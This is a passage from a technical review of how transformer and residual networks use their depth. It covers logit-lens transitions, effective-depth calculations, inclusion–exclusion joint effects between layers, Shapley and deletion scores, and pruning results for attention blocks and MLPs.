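| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

The number of layers before the transition grows with model size, while the fraction of layers changes much less. Hu and colleagues also tested versions of these models that DeepSeek trained to write out long chains of reasoning. On GSM8K, the cosine score fell from 0.73 to 0.67 for the 32B model, rose from 0.43 to 0.61 for the 7B model, and stayed the same for the other two. They concluded that these models reason better because they write more, not because they compute more deeply for each token.

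Task difficulty also made little difference. For Qwen2.5-32B, the cosine changed sign at layer 43 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday sentence completion, and at layer 46 on both GSM8K and the much harder AIME competition problems.

However, the scores disagree about how much depth is left over. For the 32B model on GSM8K, 27 per cent of the layers come after the transition by the cosine score, but only 6 per cent by the top-five score. Before the top-five transition, the early prediction shares on average at most 1.5 of its five leading tokens with the final one, so it's hard to argue that the layers just before it only refine the answer. But the logit lens can miss information that the stream already contains, which would make the transition seem later than it is. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are somewhat unstable, especially those from the logit lens. For the smallest DeepSeek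 model, the KL threshold put the transition at layer 20 on HellaSwag, layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on AIME.

To test whether a deeper model computes things that a shallower one can't, Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the stream at each layer of Qwen2.5 14B from the stream at each layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, such as the middle layers of the two models. They inferred that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more, smaller steps. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that each middle layer turns the stream less in deeper models.

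But the experiment compares only one pair of models, and the best match need not be close. Anything that only the larger model computes would show up in the remaining prediction error. Depth does help in some way. In a regression on 132 open models, Csordás and colleagues found that deeper models had better benchmark scores even after allowing for width.

### Why a 32-layer model can have an effective depth below 2

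Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, measured the accumulated stream instead of what each layer writes to it. They ran 10,000 passages of text through each of 16 language models and averaged the stream over the positions in each passage, which gave one table per layer with a row for each passage. They then compared the tables using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score that ranges from 0, when two tables have no linear relationship, to 1, when one is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other.

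Let ρ(k) be the average CKA between layers that are k apart. The effective depth of a model with L transformer layers is then

D_eff = L / (1 + 2 Σₖ (1 − k/L) ρ(k)),

with k running from 1 to L − 1. If the states at different layers are all unrelated, D_eff is L, and if they are all the same, it is 1. The formula looks complicated, but there are L − k pairs of layers at distance k, so it reduces to 1 divided by the average entry in an L × L table of CKA values, in which each layer also appears paired with itself.

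For the models with at least 7 billion weights, which have 32 to 64 layers, D_eff was between 1.15 and 2.30. Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 layers, was at 1.47. Gahtan and colleagues prove that D_eff stays below 2 even if each layer's write is unrelated to all the others, so this value doesn't show that the model uses only one or two of its layers.

Suppose the stream starts at zero and the writes are uncorrelated but have the same covariance, meaning that they vary equally and in the same way across texts. The stream after layer i is the sum of i writes. After a later layer j, it contains the same i writes and j − i others. The CKA between the two states is i/j, the fraction of the later state's writes that are also in the earlier state. The states after layers 16 and 32 therefore have a CKA of 0.5, and those after layers 31 and 32 have a CKA of 0.97.

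We can now add up the table for L = 32. The CKA values of layer j with all earlier layers sum to

(1 + 2 + … + (j − 1)) / j = (j − 1)/2,

and adding these sums for all 32 layers gives 248. Each pair appears twice in the table, and each layer has a CKA of 1 with itself, so the total is 2 × 248 + 32 = 528. The table has 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries, so

D_eff = 1,024 / 528 ≈ 1.94.

For L layers, the same calculation gives 2L/(L + 1), which is always less than 2. Adding 32 layers of completely new writes to a 32-layer model would raise the value only from 1.94 to 1.97.

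We should therefore expect a low D_eff when a network adds its writes to a running sum, so a low value can't show that layers are unused. For a 32-layer model to have a D_eff of 16, the average CKA between different layers would have to be about 0.03. The stream would have to lose almost everything it carried from one layer to the next, which skip connections are meant to prevent.

Two experiments support this interpretation. Llama 3.1 8B with random weights has a D_eff of about 1.1, although it has learned nothing that its layers could use or neglect. Gahtan and colleagues also trained small 12-layer models in which they shrank the stream before every addition. Halving it raised D_eff as a fraction of depth from 0.094 to 0.124, but the models then predicted no better than letter frequencies alone would allow.

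How far a model falls below 2L/(L + 1) is more informative. Fifteen of the 16 models were 21 to 44 per cent below it, mainly because their writes are correlated. The exception, Gemma 3 12B, also fell below it once Gahtan and colleagues corrected for the unusually large vectors at the first token.

These correlations are compatible with the nearly perpendicular writes that Liu and colleagues found, because CKA ignores rotation and perpendicular writes can carry the same information. For example, if two layers respond to the same feature of the text and each writes the feature's strength along a different axis, their writes are perpendicular but their CKA is 1.

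The following table compares the three measures.

| Measure | Unit | What a low score means | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative size of the write | One transformer layer or residual block | The layer changes the stream only slightly | Whether that small change decides the answer |
| Effect of skipping on later writes | One transformer layer, including the reactions of the layers after it | Later layers would write nearly the same thing without it | Whether the layer matters for the current prediction |
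| D_eff | The accumulated stream at all depths | The stream's states resemble each other across texts | How many layers do useful work |

### Hard tokens among easy ones

In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) object that earlier tests averaged over too many tokens. Most tokens in a worked answer are easy, even when the problem is hard. If ten tokens in a 200-token answer need eight extra layers each, the average rises by only 0.4 layers.

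They therefore used questions with a single-token answer. Each was a short story about a family, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth", from which the model had to work out how two people are related. The chains had 2 to 10 relationships. With the logit lens, they found that most smaller models started to favour the right answer at the same layer for all chain lengths, though these models often answered incorrectly. In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones.

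Curth and colleagues also changed one relationship in a story and then restored the original stream at one position and layer at a time. In longer stories, restoring it at the changed word stopped helping at an earlier layer, which means later words had already picked up the information. The models thus generally started combining information at earlier layers when they had more of it to combine. This effect is modest, like the one from the logit lens, and Curth and colleagues describe the evidence for models without special training as limited.

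The effect was clearer in GPT-2 and Pythia models after all their weights were trained on these stories. In these models, the answers to longer chains appeared in later layers. But the models did worse on chains longer than any they had trained on, perhaps because they had no spare layers.

Tokens in ordinary text also vary greatly in difficulty. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, words such as "the" first became the top-ranked prediction around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20 of 32. When Pythia-6.9B recalled a fact three tokens long, the first token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12.

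Some of the early predictions are correct by chance, since the first layers mostly predict very common words whatever the context. Gupta and colleagues checked for this by recording when a token became the top prediction for the last time instead of the first, and the word types followed a similar order.

When the same study tested multiple-choice questions, the permitted answers, such as A, B, C and D, were at the top of the ranking by the middle of the model, and the later layers chose among them. In this case, refining the probabilities is answering the question, so late layers are not necessarily wasted just because they mainly adjust the output distribution. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) similarly reports that early layers matter most for scoring given text, but that middle and deep layers are essential for reasoning and generation.

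### Questions with hidden steps

To answer "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", a model has to recall that Nikola Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. If it must answer immediately, both steps have to happen inside the network, unless it has memorised the combination or found a shortcut. Success on such questions is evidence that later layers build on the results of earlier ones.

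*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 per cent of two-step questions and 34 per cent of three-step ones without writing anything down first. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 31 and 7 per cent, better than the newer Opus 4.5. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without …* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is much better at such questions than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

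Learning to recall facts in two steps seems to take a great deal of training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) compares model designs with up to 8 billion weights and a trillion training tokens. All of them could give a person's year of birth almost without error. When they first had to identify the person through someone else, most did little better than guessing, and only the 8-billion-weight transformers reached about 50 per cent accuracy. These models had enough layers for two steps, so a model can have the depth it needs without learning to use it.

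The steps may not appear in order across layers, so matching each step with a group of layers can be misleading. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) found that, at the last token of a question, the final answer was often readable at an earlier layer than the intermediate facts it supposedly depends on. Either the models take shortcuts, or they use the intermediate facts in a form or at a position that the readout misses. Either way, the layer at which a fact becomes readable is a poor guide to when the model computes it.

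The newer results weaken the broad claim that language models don't combine intermediate results within a single pass. They provide less evidence about how much depth the models use, because two or three steps might take only a small part of a deep network. Outside researchers also can't measure this by skipping layers in Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-6 Astra.

### Does training determine how much depth a model uses?

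The drop in the middle of Llama 3.1 could come from the transformer architecture, from the way Meta trained the model, or from the task of predicting text. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, and these models did use deeper layers for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger when the models weren't trained to predict the questions, which are mostly unpredictable. Fine-tuning a 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model on the same kind of problem made little difference. Curth and colleagues got contrasting results when they fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia, and nobody has yet explained why.

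Growing a model during training also changes how it uses its layers. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) compares ordinary models with ones that start shallow and gain layers as they train. The grown models had higher depth scores, most clearly on maths, and skipping their late layers did considerably more damage. Scaling down the outputs of normalisation in deeper layers, a different method meant to make late layers more useful, lowered the depth score in the 1.7-billion-weight model.

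Other work tries to limit the growth of the stream. Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, link better use of depth to several kinds of sparsity, including mixture-of-experts designs, which activate only some of their MLP weights for each token. The design in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* rescales every write to turn the stream by a controlled amount, which evens out the contributions of early and late layers. The attention residuals in *Depth Memory* make the input to a block an average, so it need not grow with depth. Measurements on Llama 3.1 may therefore be a poor guide to models with these designs.

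## What do layers compute only when they act together?

Most of the tests so far remove one layer at a time. The resulting damage combines what the layer does alone with what it does jointly with other layers, and these tests can't separate the two. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, separate them using inclusion–exclusion. They define the connected component of a set of layers as the part of a computation that appears only when every layer in the set is present.

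### From two layers to any number

Let h be the stream that enters the first of two neighbouring transformer layers, and let f₁ and f₂ be the layers' writes, each covering both attention and MLP. With both layers in place, the second one writes f₂(h + f₁(h)). Without the first, it would write f₂(h). The connected component is the difference:

U = f₂(h + f₁(h)) − f₂(h).

If U is zero, the first layer doesn't affect what the second layer writes, and the two could run in parallel with the same result. Csordás and colleagues measured the same change in the second layer's write when they skipped a layer.

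The inclusion–exclusion formula for two blocks gives the same U from four runs: with both layers, only the first, only the second, and neither. If the layers are linear, U is A₂A₁h, the output of the path through both layers; if they aren't, U differs from that path's output. The table shows this calculation for the earlier two-block network, where y₀ = 1, f₁(y) = 2y and f₂(y) = max(0, y − 2).

| Blocks present | Output | Part not explained by smaller sets |
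|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 |
| Block 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Block 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 4 | 1 |

Unlike the separate path outputs, the four parts add up to the correct output, 4. The method doesn't divide the joint part, 1, between the two blocks. Dividing it requires a further convention, such as the Shapley value.

For a set T of k layers, let F(S) be the stream after running only the layers in the subset S, in their usual order. The connected component is

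U(T) = Σ (−1)^(k − |S|) F(S),

where the sum runs over all subsets S of T and |S| is the number of layers in S. With three layers, we take the result of running all three, subtract the results for the three pairs, add those for the three single layers and subtract the input.

Suppose the stream starts at 1 and layers 1 and 2 each write 1 whatever their input. If layer 3 writes the square of its input, it writes 1 when neither earlier layer is present, 4 when one is and 9 when both are, so the connected component of all three layers is 9 − 4 − 4 + 1 = 2. If layer 3 instead doubles its input, the component is 6 − 4 − 4 + 2 = 0. Layer 3 still depends on both earlier layers, but their effects on it add up.

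Each subset needs its own run, because a nonlinear layer's output for one input doesn't determine its output for another. A set of k layers has 2ᵏ subsets, so six layers take 64 runs and the 54 blocks of ResNet-110 would take 2⁵⁴. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* reduces the number of subsets by treating all later attention blocks as one unit and all later MLP blocks as another. With two units, splitting up the effect of a small change takes only four calculations.

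The connected components of all the subsets add up exactly to the output, without the remainder that Taylor and jet expansions leave. But any quantity that depends on a set of on/off switches can be split this way, so the exactness is not evidence about how a network works. The split is also not unique. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) shows that a model's output can be split exactly either into effects that need all of a group of input words or into effects that need any one of them. The second version amounts to starting from the complete input and measuring how much each removal lowers the output. In the two-block network, removing block 1 lowers the output by 3, removing block 2 lowers it by 1, and removing both lowers it by 3. Measured from the intact network, the blocks therefore have separate effects of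 3 and 1 and a joint effect of −1, instead of 2, 0 and 1.

### Joint effects grow during training

Kim and Lim measured connected components in seven open models (five Pythia models, OLMo-1B and Amber-7B) whose developers published copies saved during training. They scored every run of two to six neighbouring layers by dividing the length of the connected component by the length of the last layer's actual write. Between the earliest available copy of each model and the latest one they used, the score rose in all 35 combinations of model and number of layers. The table gives results for four of the models.

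| Model | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers | 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.35 to 0.62 | 0.14 to 0.54 | 0.06 to 0.58 | 0.03 to 0.72 | 0.02 to 0.98 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.30 to 0.54 | 0.11 to 0.54 | 0.05 to 0.66 | 0.03 to 0.99 | 0.02 to 1.40 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.39 to 0.80 | 0.19 to 0.74 | 0.12 to 0.79 | 0.08 to 0.93 | 0.07 to 1.08 |
| Amber-7B | 0.30 to 0.52 | 0.12 to 0.36 | 0.06 to 0.32 | 0.04 to 0.32 | 0.03 to 0.37 |

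The smallest increase was a factor of 1.62, for pairs of layers in Pythia-1B. In Pythia-1.4B, the scores stayed near their starting values for roughly the first 2 billion tokens of training and then rose. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) reports a similar development in Pythia-1B using a different measure, the information that pairs of attention heads carry only together.

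The score can exceed 1, so it can't be read as the share of a write that comes from joint computation. If a layer would write 3 by itself but writes 1 after its predecessor, the connected component is −2 and the score is 2. Scores for different numbers of layers are also hard to compare. The connected component of six layers is a sum, with alternating signs, of 32 versions of the last layer's write. If these were unrelated vectors of equal length, the score would be about √32, or 5.7, compared with 1.4 for two layers. So the rise from 0.54 to 1.40 across the Pythia-6.9B row doesn't mean that the model relies more on groups of six layers than on pairs.

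The growth within each column is more meaningful, but it has two possible causes. Layers may learn to use one another's results. They may also become specialised for the inputs they normally receive, and produce erratic outputs when several of their neighbours are missing. Kim and Lim acknowledge that skipping layers creates states that don't occur in the intact model.

### Deleting the joint part

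To test whether the connected component matters for predictions, Kim and Lim subtracted it from the stream just after the last layer of the group and ran the rest of the model as usual. For two layers, this leaves h + f₁(h) + f₂(h), which is what the model would compute if both layers received the same input. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length.

Deleting the connected component did more damage than deleting the random vector in all 35 combinations. For three layers of Pythia-6.9B, it multiplied perplexity by 809, compared with 2.0 for the random vector. The model's normal perplexity on the test text is 19.3, so its uncertainty rose from that of a choice among about 19 equally likely tokens to that of a choice among more than 15,000. The gaps were much smaller in Amber-7B, for instance 1.8 against 1.05 for three layers and 1.1 against 1.04 for four. For six layers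 of Pythia-6.9B, the factors were close (1,253 for the connected component against 898 for the random vector), so that comparison is not very informative.

Random vectors that favour no direction, which Kim and Lim used, are also a lenient control. Lee and Heimersheim (2024, *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*) compared them in GPT-2 small with random vectors that vary in the same directions as the model's real states. At equal length, the second kind changed the predictions more. They also re-examined a kind of error vector that other researchers had thought abnormally harmful, and at most layers its effect looked fairly ordinary compared with that of the second kind. A better control is unlikely to close a gap of 809 to 2, but it could easily close the one between 1.1 and 1.04.

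Deleting the connected component can also add errors. For three layers, the remaining stream is a combination of the seven runs in which at least one layer was missing, so if one of those runs goes badly wrong, its errors enter the model. The resulting damage is good evidence that the later layers need the last layer's normal write, but weaker evidence that the deleted vector was itself a useful piece of computation.

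### Why similar layers can be costly to remove

Developers who want a smaller model often look for layers whose input and output are similar, assuming that such layers do little. Kim and Lim compared this approach with their own score. In all seven models, pairs of layers with more similar states (by CKA) tended to have weaker connected components, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.66. They then used each criterion to choose two, three or four consecutive layers to remove. In the Pythia models, the two criteria often did about equally well. The table gives the perplexity of Amber-7B after each removal, compared with 11.0 for the intact model.

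| Layers removed | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar states | 55.7 | 32.1 | 49.9 |
| Least similar states | 26.9 | 25.7 | 34.8 |
| Weakest joint computation | 23.8 | 33.3 | 40.7 |
| Strongest joint computation | 26.7 | 34.3 | 44.9 |

Removing the most similar layers did more damage than removing the least similar ones every time. Similarity was practically useless for ranking the groups (its correlations with the damage were 0.18, 0.01 and −0.07, whereas a useful guide would have a clearly negative correlation), while the joint score had correlations of 0.57, 0.49 and 0.32. Even so, removing the layers with the weakest joint computation did only slightly less damage than removing those with the strongest. For three and four layers, removing the least similar group did less damage than removing either of these.

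Part of the problem is that neighbouring states late in a running sum have a high CKA even if every write is completely new, as the calculation for D_eff showed. Choosing layers by similarity therefore tends to select late ones, and in Amber-7B it picked groups between layers 26 and 29. A small write can also be essential if later layers amplify it. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, prove that a transformer can have perfect accuracy and lose all of it when we remove the layer that turns the stream least. They also found a real example in an OLMo model, where layer 16 barely turns the stream but removing it lowered accuracy by 66 per cent on average across ten datasets.

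Weak joint computation between two layers doesn't make them safe to remove, because each layer may have important effects on its own. In Pythia-1B, layers 1 and 2 had the weakest joint computation of any pair, but removing them raised perplexity from 30.4 to 233.1. Removing the pair with the strongest joint computation raised it only to 90.6.

The Amber-7B results also show how much the effect of removing a layer depends on which others are present. Removing layers 27 and 28 gave a perplexity of 55.7, but removing layer 29 as well lowered it to 32.1. *Accordion* (2026) reports a similar case within a single layer, where removing only the MLP's write raised the loss by 10.23 thousandths of a nat per token, but removing the attention block's write as well raised it by only 9.07.

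Hinostroza and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the damage from removing each layer directly, removing the least needed one, and then measuring all the others again. When they removed a quarter of Llama 3 8B this way, choosing the layers separately for each task, average accuracy was 67.5 per cent, compared with 59.5 per cent for the cosine method and 70.0 per cent for the intact model. But after a little retraining, removing a quarter of the layers at random did nearly as well. Since retraining can repair much of the initial damage, that part must come from the remaining layers receiving unfamiliar inputs.

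### Groups of blocks in a whole image network

Kim and Lim's limit of six neighbouring layers excludes joint effects between distant parts of a model. Yan and colleagues' exhaustive tests on ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 include these effects, but they measure changes in the image-class scores instead of in the stream.

The squared effects peaked at fairly large groups partly because there are more medium-sized groups, but larger groups also tend to have larger individual effects. For the score of the predicted class, the squared effect of all 8 blocks of ResNet-18 together was on average 32 times that of a single block. For the 16 blocks of ResNet-34, it was 341 times.

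If a few groups accounted for most of an answer, they might make good units for explaining it. In ResNet-18, the largest half of the 255 effects make up 99.7 per cent of their total squared size, and adding up only these gives the same top class as the full network for 88 per cent of images. In ResNet-34, the largest half of the 65,535 effects make up 97.9 per cent of the total but give the same top class for only 0.6 per cent of images. Yan and colleagues needed 99.5 per cent of the effects on average to bring the error in the scores below 10 per cent.

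When the large effects cancel, the small ones determine the result. For example, 100 − 60 − 41 + 2 = 1. Dropping the 2 keeps more than 99.9 per cent of the sum of the squared terms but changes the result to −1. For the same reason, leaving out just the joint effect of all 16 blocks, and keeping the other 65,534 effects, preserved the top class for only 2.1 per cent of images.

Yan and colleagues also asked whether different images rely on different groups, and concluded that ordinary residual networks perform "implicit soft routing", by analogy with mixture-of-experts models. The evidence is modest, because when they listed the largest 13 per cent or so of the effects for each image, the lists were mostly the same. In ResNet-18, the overlap between two images' lists (the number of groups on both divided by the number on either) averaged 0.83 for images of the same class and 0.82 for images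 of different classes. The difference is tiny but real, since it disappeared when they shuffled the class labels.

The lists differed more between classes when Yan and colleagues ranked effects by their influence on the predicted class alone. By finding the most similar list of the 32 largest effects, they could then identify an image's class 24 per cent of the time in ResNet-18 and 10 per cent in ResNet-34, compared with 0.1 per cent by chance. But this ranking uses a different output for each predicted class, so the method itself introduces some of the class information. Harder images did not involve noticeably more or larger groups. The strongest correlation between any measure of difficulty and any measure of complexity was 0.09.

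All these effects are measured relative to a network with every block skipped, and most of the combinations lack about half the blocks. A network that worked only with all 16 blocks present would have a single joint effect, involving all 16, even though removing any one block would break it. The networks that Veit and colleagues tested could survive the loss of a few blocks and still have large joint effects on this measure.

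### Cooperation, correction and backup

Both papers find large joint effects among layers or blocks, which would be zero if each contributed independently. This is strong evidence against treating a trained network as a collection of separate contributors. Kim and Lim conclude that deep models don't just accumulate independent refinements.

Refinements could still depend on one another. Suppose the correct value is 8, the stream starts at 0 and each layer removes half of the remaining error. The first layer writes 4 and the second writes 2. Without the first, the second would write 4, so the connected component is 2 − 4 = −2, as large in magnitude as the second layer's write. The score is 1, which is higher than the average for pairs in any of the seven models, and it stays at 1 for three or more layers in this example. We would therefore expect a high score if each layer corrected the error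 left by earlier ones, which is what iterative refinement usually means.

Joint effects can also come from redundancy, when components can compensate for each other's loss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines attention heads that supply the right name in sentences like the earlier one about Alice and Bob. Ablating the three main heads lowered the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, because backup heads compensated. Ablating all eleven main and backup heads lowered it by 1.30, almost twice the sum of their separate effects (0.67).

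The sign of a joint effect helps separate these cases. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses it to distinguish attention heads that achieve more together from heads that duplicate one another. For two layers, we could similarly check whether the connected component points with the second layer's write or against it. Kim and Lim report only the component's length, and Yan and colleagues' main totals use squares, so we can't tell from either result how much of the joint computation builds something new and how much is correction or backup.

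Paths still describe the routes signals can take, and Yan and colleagues say they don't dispute this. But when a write depends on several earlier ones in combination, no single path, layer or block accounts for it. The connected component assigns the part that depends on the combination to the whole group, but the number of groups doubles with every added layer.

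## How does the size of the unit change its measured contribution?

If two blocks achieve an effect only together, that effect belongs to the pair. Researchers still often want one number per block, to rank the blocks or decide which to delete. Several methods produce such a number, and they divide the joint effect between the blocks differently. The number also depends on the size of the unit, which may be an attention head, a residual block, a transformer layer or a group of layers.

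### Four scores for a block

The two-block network with y₀ = 1, f₁(y) = 2y and f₂(y) = max(0, y − 2) outputs 1 with neither block, 3 with only block 1, 1 with only block 2 and 4 with both. We can score a unit by

- its write, the amount it adds to the stream in the intact network
- its deletion score, the amount by which the output falls if we remove the unit and keep all the others
- its solo score, the amount by which the output rises if we add the unit to a network that lacks all the others
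- its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. This is the average amount the unit adds if we switch the units on one at a time, taken over all possible orders.

The order in which we switch the blocks on doesn't change where they sit in the network. Block 1 adds 2 if we switch it on first and 3 if we switch it on second, so its Shapley value is 2.5. Block 2 adds 0 if we switch it on first and 1 if we switch it on second, so its Shapley value is 0.5.

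| Unit | Write | Deletion score | Solo score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Block 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sum of the two rows above | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Both blocks merged into one unit | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The blocks raise the output from 1 to 4, so they contribute 3 in total, but their deletion scores add up to 4. Deleting block 1 removes its write of 2 and also block 2's write of 1, because block 2's input then falls below its threshold. Deleting block 2 removes only its own write of 1. That write depends on both blocks, so the deletion scores count it twice.

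The solo scores leave out the interaction between the two blocks, and the Shapley value gives half of it to each block. The writes credit it entirely to block 2, because a block's write is what it adds once all the earlier blocks are on. In this example, the writes are the contributions under one of the orders that the Shapley value averages over, the order in which the network runs.

A unit's direct effect is its influence through its own write, and its total effect also includes the reactions of later blocks. Block 1 has a direct effect of 2 and a total effect of 3. When we merge the blocks, there is no other unit to share a joint part with, so all four scores agree. But we can't tell from the merged score what happens inside the unit.

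Deletion scores can also be too low. Suppose either of two units is enough to produce an outcome worth 1. Each unit then scores 0, because deleting it alone changes nothing, even though deleting both eliminates the outcome. The table compares this case with one where the outcome requires both units.

| Score | Both units necessary | Either unit sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion score of each unit | 1 | 0 |
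| Solo score of each unit | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each unit | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Any score of the merged pair | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley values are the same in both columns, so they can't tell us whether the network would survive the loss of one unit.

### Merging some units changes the scores of others

Grouping units can change their Shapley values even when the network stays the same. Suppose an outcome worth 1 occurs only if units A, B and C are all present. The last unit we switch on adds the whole 1. A comes last in two of the six possible orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3. If we treat B and C as a single unit, A comes last in one of the two possible orders, so its value rises to 1/2 and the combined share of B and C falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

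If a transformer's answer requires a certain MLP and all 12 heads of an attention block, the MLP's Shapley value is 1/13 when every head is a unit and 1/2 when the attention block is one unit. A Shapley value therefore means little without the full list of units.

A's deletion score is 1 and its solo score is 0 whether or not we merge B and C. The deletion score measures the effect of removing A when everything else is present, and the solo score measures the effect of adding A when everything else is missing, so neither depends on how we divide the rest of the network. They change only when we change what A includes.

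### A transformer layer as one unit or two

In a standard transformer layer, the MLP reads what the attention block has just written. With input x, attention block a and MLP m, the layer writes

a(x) + m(x + a(x)).

If we delete only the attention block, the layer writes m(x), so the loss is a(x) + m(x + a(x)) − m(x). If we delete only the MLP, the loss is m(x + a(x)). Together, these two losses exceed the layer's whole write by

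m(x + a(x)) − m(x),

which is the connected component of the two blocks. Deleting them one at a time counts the MLP's response to attention twice, just as the deletion scores in the two-block network count the joint 1 twice.

In some models, such as GPT-J and the Pythia models, attention and the MLP in each layer both read the same input x, so the layer writes a(x) + m(x). Removing both therefore changes the layer's output by exactly the sum of the changes from removing each alone. Their effects on the model's predictions can still interact, because later layers respond to both writes together.

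Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, used this property of Pythia-410M to compare the two kinds of block. They zeroed the writes of all attention blocks from some layer k to the last, then did the same for the MLPs. For each k, they recorded how far the model's original top-ranked next token fell in the ranking.

Stopping the MLPs from an early layer pushed the original choice down by several orders of magnitude, while stopping attention lowered it much less. The prediction's uncertainty also stayed fairly close to normal without attention, unless attention stopped at the very first layer. Stopping the MLPs made the model far too uncertain or far too confident, depending on k. Nishikawa and colleagues suggest that attention mainly combines information from different positions and that the MLPs then refine the prediction at each position.

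The results fit this division of labour but don't establish it. They come from one model and two prompts. Each MLP has about twice as many weights as an attention block, so the comparison matches the number of blocks but not their size. Starting at a later layer also deletes fewer blocks, which alone would tend to reduce the damage. Nishikawa and colleagues acknowledge that zeroing a write can put the model in a state it never normally reaches, and that they haven't compared it with other kinds of ablation, such as replacing the write with an average one.

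### What happens when we delete eight of each?

Most of the evidence on unit size comes from depth pruning, which deletes whole parts of a model to reduce the compute it needs to run. Early work on language models mostly deleted whole layers. ShortGPT (2024) removes the layers whose input and output are most similar. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* reports that some open models could lose up to half of their layers with little loss of accuracy on question-answering tests, given a small amount of retraining to repair the damage.

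He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, compared deleting whole layers with deleting separate attention blocks or MLPs, without retraining. For each kind of unit, they deleted the ones whose output was most similar to their input. The table gives average scores on eight tests, in per cent, and the gain in speed for Mistral 7B.

| Deleted | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Speed of Mistral 7B |
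|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.2 | 70.3 | 1.00× |
| 8 attention blocks | 68.1 | 69.8 | 1.23× |
| 8 MLPs | 61.9 | 53.4 | 1.06× |
| 8 transformer layers | 60.7 | 58.6 | 1.32× |

Deleting attention blocks clearly did the least damage. In Mistral 7B, deleting eight MLPs did more damage than deleting eight whole layers, each of which contains an MLP. This may be because an attention block's output does harm when the MLP that normally follows is missing. But the comparison doesn't prove this, since MLPs and layers were ranked separately and the deleted MLPs may not have come from the deleted layers.

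The effect of deleting blocks also depends on model size. Deleting half of the attention blocks lowered Llama 3 8B's average score on four tests from 67.6 to 55.4, but lowered Llama 3 70B's only from 75.1 to 73.3. These scores and the results in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* come from an earlier generation of models, so the same fractions may not apply to current ones.

The damage from deleting the same number of MLPs depends heavily on which ones researchers choose. He, Sun and colleagues found that deleting four MLPs from Mistral 7B lowered accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, only from 62.5 to 61.7 per cent. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) cites another study in which deleting four MLPs from Mistral lowered the score from over 60 to under 30 per cent. For attention, both studies found scores of about 60 per cent after 12 deletions.

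Removing equal numbers of attention blocks and MLPs also removes different amounts of the model. In Llama 2 7B, an attention block has about 67 million weights and an MLP about 135 million. *A deeper look at depth pruning of LLMs* (2024), which also found attention easier to prune, notes this limitation of its own comparison. *BlockPruner* (Zhong, Wan and colleagues, 2024) compared the two at equal shares of the weights. Deleting only attention blocks did less damage than deleting only MLPs until about 17 per cent of the weights were gone, after which deleting more attention blocks sharply reduced performance. In Llama 2 7B, that share is about 17 of the 32 attention blocks, but only eight or nine MLPs. The smaller size of attention blocks therefore doesn't fully explain why so many of them are dispensable, though the remaining ones are essential.

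Nearly all of these comparisons concern language models. *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports no earlier study that measured the effect of removing single attention blocks and MLPs, without repair, across a range of vision models.

### Does a finer unit give a better ranking?

Zhong and colleagues also tested whether it helps to treat attention blocks and MLPs as separate units. Like Hinostroza and colleagues, they repeatedly removed the least needed block and remeasured the rest, but they used perplexity as the measure. They compared this with the same procedure for whole layers, and with a one-shot version that measures every block once and removes all the lowest-scoring blocks together. Each version removed 20 to 26 per cent of the weights. The table gives average accuracy on five tests.

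| Model | Blocks, measured again after each removal | Whole layers, measured again | Blocks, measured once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60.2 | 58.6 | 55.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 64.5 | 62.9 | 58.6 |
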